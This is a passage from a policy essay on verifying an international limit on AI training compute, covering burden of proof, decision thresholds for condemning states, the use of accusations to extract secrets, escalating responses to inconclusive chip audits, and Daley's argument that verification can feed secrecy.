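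These options can apply to different parts of the same accusation. For declared data centres, the accused state should have to account for its chips, because it has the records and agreed to keep them. For hidden ones, the accuser should have to name a place and give some reason for suspecting it, because nobody can search a whole country. The agreement could list requests that a state must answer, such as producing a log whose fingerprint it has already handed over, and make refusal a procedural violation. If a request is more intrusive, the state could offer other evidence instead, as the chemical weapons treaty allows.

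### Which mistake is worse

The body will sometimes condemn an innocent state and sometimes miss a violation. If it could give only those two answers, it would do best to condemn whenever

**chance of guilt > harm of a wrongful finding ÷ (harm of a wrongful finding + harm of a missed violation)**

If condemning an innocent state is as bad as missing a violation, the threshold is 50%, and a refusal that only a tenth of innocent states would make is just enough to condemn. If missing a violation is nine times as bad as condemning an innocent state, the threshold falls to 10%. In the example, the chance of guilt is already 10% before anyone looks at any evidence, so the body would condemn practically every state that a rival accused.

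Many supporters of a limit would put the ratio far above nine. Scher and colleagues want the limit because they fear that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and they call even a 10% chance of that unacceptable. Panda observes that governments find it harder to leave worst cases out of their planning when a technology's consequences are more serious. Under these assumptions, the formula gives an absurd result.

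The formula leaves out how states would react. A government that expects to be condemned whatever it does has little reason to obey the limit, keep records or remain in the agreement. A missed violation of the MIRI limit is also usually not a catastrophe, because models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations already exist. But the main fault is that the formula allows only two answers. A body that can also ask questions, seal equipment or increase its checks can act before deciding whether a state is guilty. When the evidence is weak, it can take steps that would burden an innocent state only slightly, and save heavier steps for stronger evidence.

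### Accusations as a way to extract secrets

If an accusation forces a rival to disclose something, governments will make accusations for that purpose. Even a yes-or-no test can reveal a good deal if the accuser can repeat it with a different threshold each time. The accuser could ask whether the state's largest run exceeded half the limit, then a quarter or three-quarters depending on the answer, and so on. Ten answers would reveal the size of a lawful run to within a thousandth of the limit. The agreement should therefore allow only the question the rule requires, which is whether a run exceeded the limit of 10²⁴.

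False accusations also make a refusal to disclose weaker evidence against states that are guilty. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 accused states were guilty. If accusers faced no consequences, and governments accused another 4,000 innocent states to see what they would reveal, only 2% of accused states would be guilty. The chance that a state refusing to disclose was guilty would then fall from 51% to about 16%, even if states responded to accusations in the same way as before.

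Negotiators could discourage accusations made in order to spy by charging the accuser for inspections that find nothing, or by requiring it to open a comparable site of its own. The second would be a better deterrent, because a rich government would pay for an inspection that reveals a rival's methods, but it would also deter some honest accusers with secrets of their own. Keeping the detailed results from the accuser would reduce the temptation to spy further and with fewer drawbacks, although the MIRI draft would not allow it.

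### Five responses to an unclear result

Baker and colleagues set out five increasingly forceful responses to inconclusive evidence. The 60-day example shows how they might work. Suppose an audit of the 20,000 chips finds that 10²⁴ operations are unaccounted for, and the state says that about 480 chips were broken for all 60 days.

The body would begin by asking for clarification. Baker and colleagues note that arms control scholars have found permanent consultative commissions useful for this, because experts from both sides can settle a misunderstanding before politicians turn it into a dispute. The state would supply the serial numbers of the broken chips and the repair requests it sent the manufacturer at the time. An honest state with good records might clear itself within days.

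If doubts remained, the body could open a focused investigation, applying its usual methods more intensively to the suspicious part. It could test the 480 chips and re-run more of the declared work from the same weeks. A cheat could have broken the chips after the run, so the dates on the repair requests would matter as much as the chips' condition. The investigation would take the state time and money, which would give it a reason to keep better records next time. Baker and colleagues compare such an investigation to the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of having a nuclear plant's entire stock measured again when the figures don't add up.

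Verification would then become more intrusive. With the state's agreement, tests could output more than yes or no. Hourly counts of operations over the 60 days would come to 1,440 numbers, or about three kilobytes. That is far too little to contain a model's weights, but Baker and colleagues warn that outputs measured in kilobytes could leak an algorithm or small amounts of data. The counts would also show when the state's jobs started and stopped. After that, people could examine the records directly, beginning with state employees who already have access to them. The body's inspectors would read the code only as a last resort.

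In an emergency, the body could demand that the state switch off some or all of the chips during the investigation as a precaution. Baker and colleagues use a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100 in one of their estimates. At that price, switching off all 20,000 chips would cost about $960,000 a day, and switching off 480 would cost about $23,000. If those 480 chips are broken, the state loses nothing by letting inspectors seal them, so it should offer this before anyone asks.

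A pause can stop a run in progress, but it can't undo a finished one and does nothing about a hidden site. Commercial rivals would also be tempted to misuse it. For checks that can also be used for enforcement, Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. That would make abuse harder, but it would also slow the response to a real violation, which matters because the full cluster needs only 35 hours to complete a forbidden run.

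The last response is a partial penalty, or a penalty imposed with some probability. It is meant to deter a state from committing a series of small violations, each too unclear to punish. A single unclear result is poor grounds for punishment, but a pattern is better. Suppose the body audits the cluster every 60 days, or six times a year, and imposes a penalty after three failures in a year. An honest state that fails 5% of its audits by chance would face about a 0.2% risk of a penalty each year. A cheating state whose hidden runs were small enough that it failed only half its audits would face a 66% risk.

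This works only if the honest state's failures are independent. If the body always overestimates that cluster's utilisation, the state will fail audit after audit for the same innocent reason. The body should therefore respond to repeated failures by re-examining its estimate before it imposes a penalty.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that better checks can make an agreement harder to reach, contrary to the assumption so far. A state that fears what a rival might infer from its records will restrict access to them, which leaves the rival less sure that the state is complying. Better analysis may let the rival learn more about compliance from the limited records, but it also lets the rival infer more about other matters. The inspected state then plans for the worst case and restricts access further, while the rival asks for more.

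Records that look harmless could still reveal secrets. Daley suggests that a series of signed summaries could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns in chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. In the 60-day example, the state cleared itself by handing over this kind of information, a list of 480 broken chips. A rival could combine such records with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published research. The rival could also store them and analyse them again five years later with more capable AI.

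Domestic politics adds to the pressure. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes arguments over whether a state could muffle an underground test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how well it would work. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty. Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same with hidden clusters of 100 chips. Meeting their demands would take more intrusive checks, which would revive the fear of spying.

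The argument is persuasive for records that leave the country, but less so for proofs designed to reveal a single fact. A rival with better AI can't extract a model's weights from one truthful "yes", however long it keeps the answer. The fingerprints of committed records also give it nothing to analyse, as long as the files themselves stay in the country. Daley accepts that a well-specified zero-knowledge protocol can limit what it reveals, under stated assumptions, and mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. Nobody has shown that leakage could be limited in the same way across a whole inspection system facing a hostile government.

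Some monitoring also gives assurance without access to sensitive sites. Panda points to the network that monitors for nuclear tests entirely from a distance. The nearest equivalents for AI are records of chip sales and satellite pictures of power stations, which a rival will collect whatever the accused state discloses.

The refusal example suggests a loop that counteracts the harmful one. When proof reveals fewer secrets, more innocent states provide it, so the states that still refuse stand out and the body has fewer cases to investigate. Which loop is stronger depends on whether engineers improve the protection of secrets as fast as they improve detection. Daley does not estimate the harmful loop's strength, and it can't be measured while no agreement is in force.

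Daley's remedies are meant only to slow the loop. The main one is "filterability", which means that inspectors should be able to separate the fact they need from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected and kept. Researchers would test each tool for what it leaks when someone uses it repeatedly or combines its results with other data. They would also test claims about possible cheating. The threats would be agreed beforehand, the funding disclosed and the results repeated independently, so that opponents could not keep inventing new objections each time a deal came close.

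Governments could start this work before they negotiate. Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing methods later used in the system for verifying the nuclear test ban, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing. The process would also need quick challenges and consequences that escalate in stages, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access. If the body discovers a forbidden run only after the state has trained and copied the model, the finding may be correct but too late to serve as a warning.
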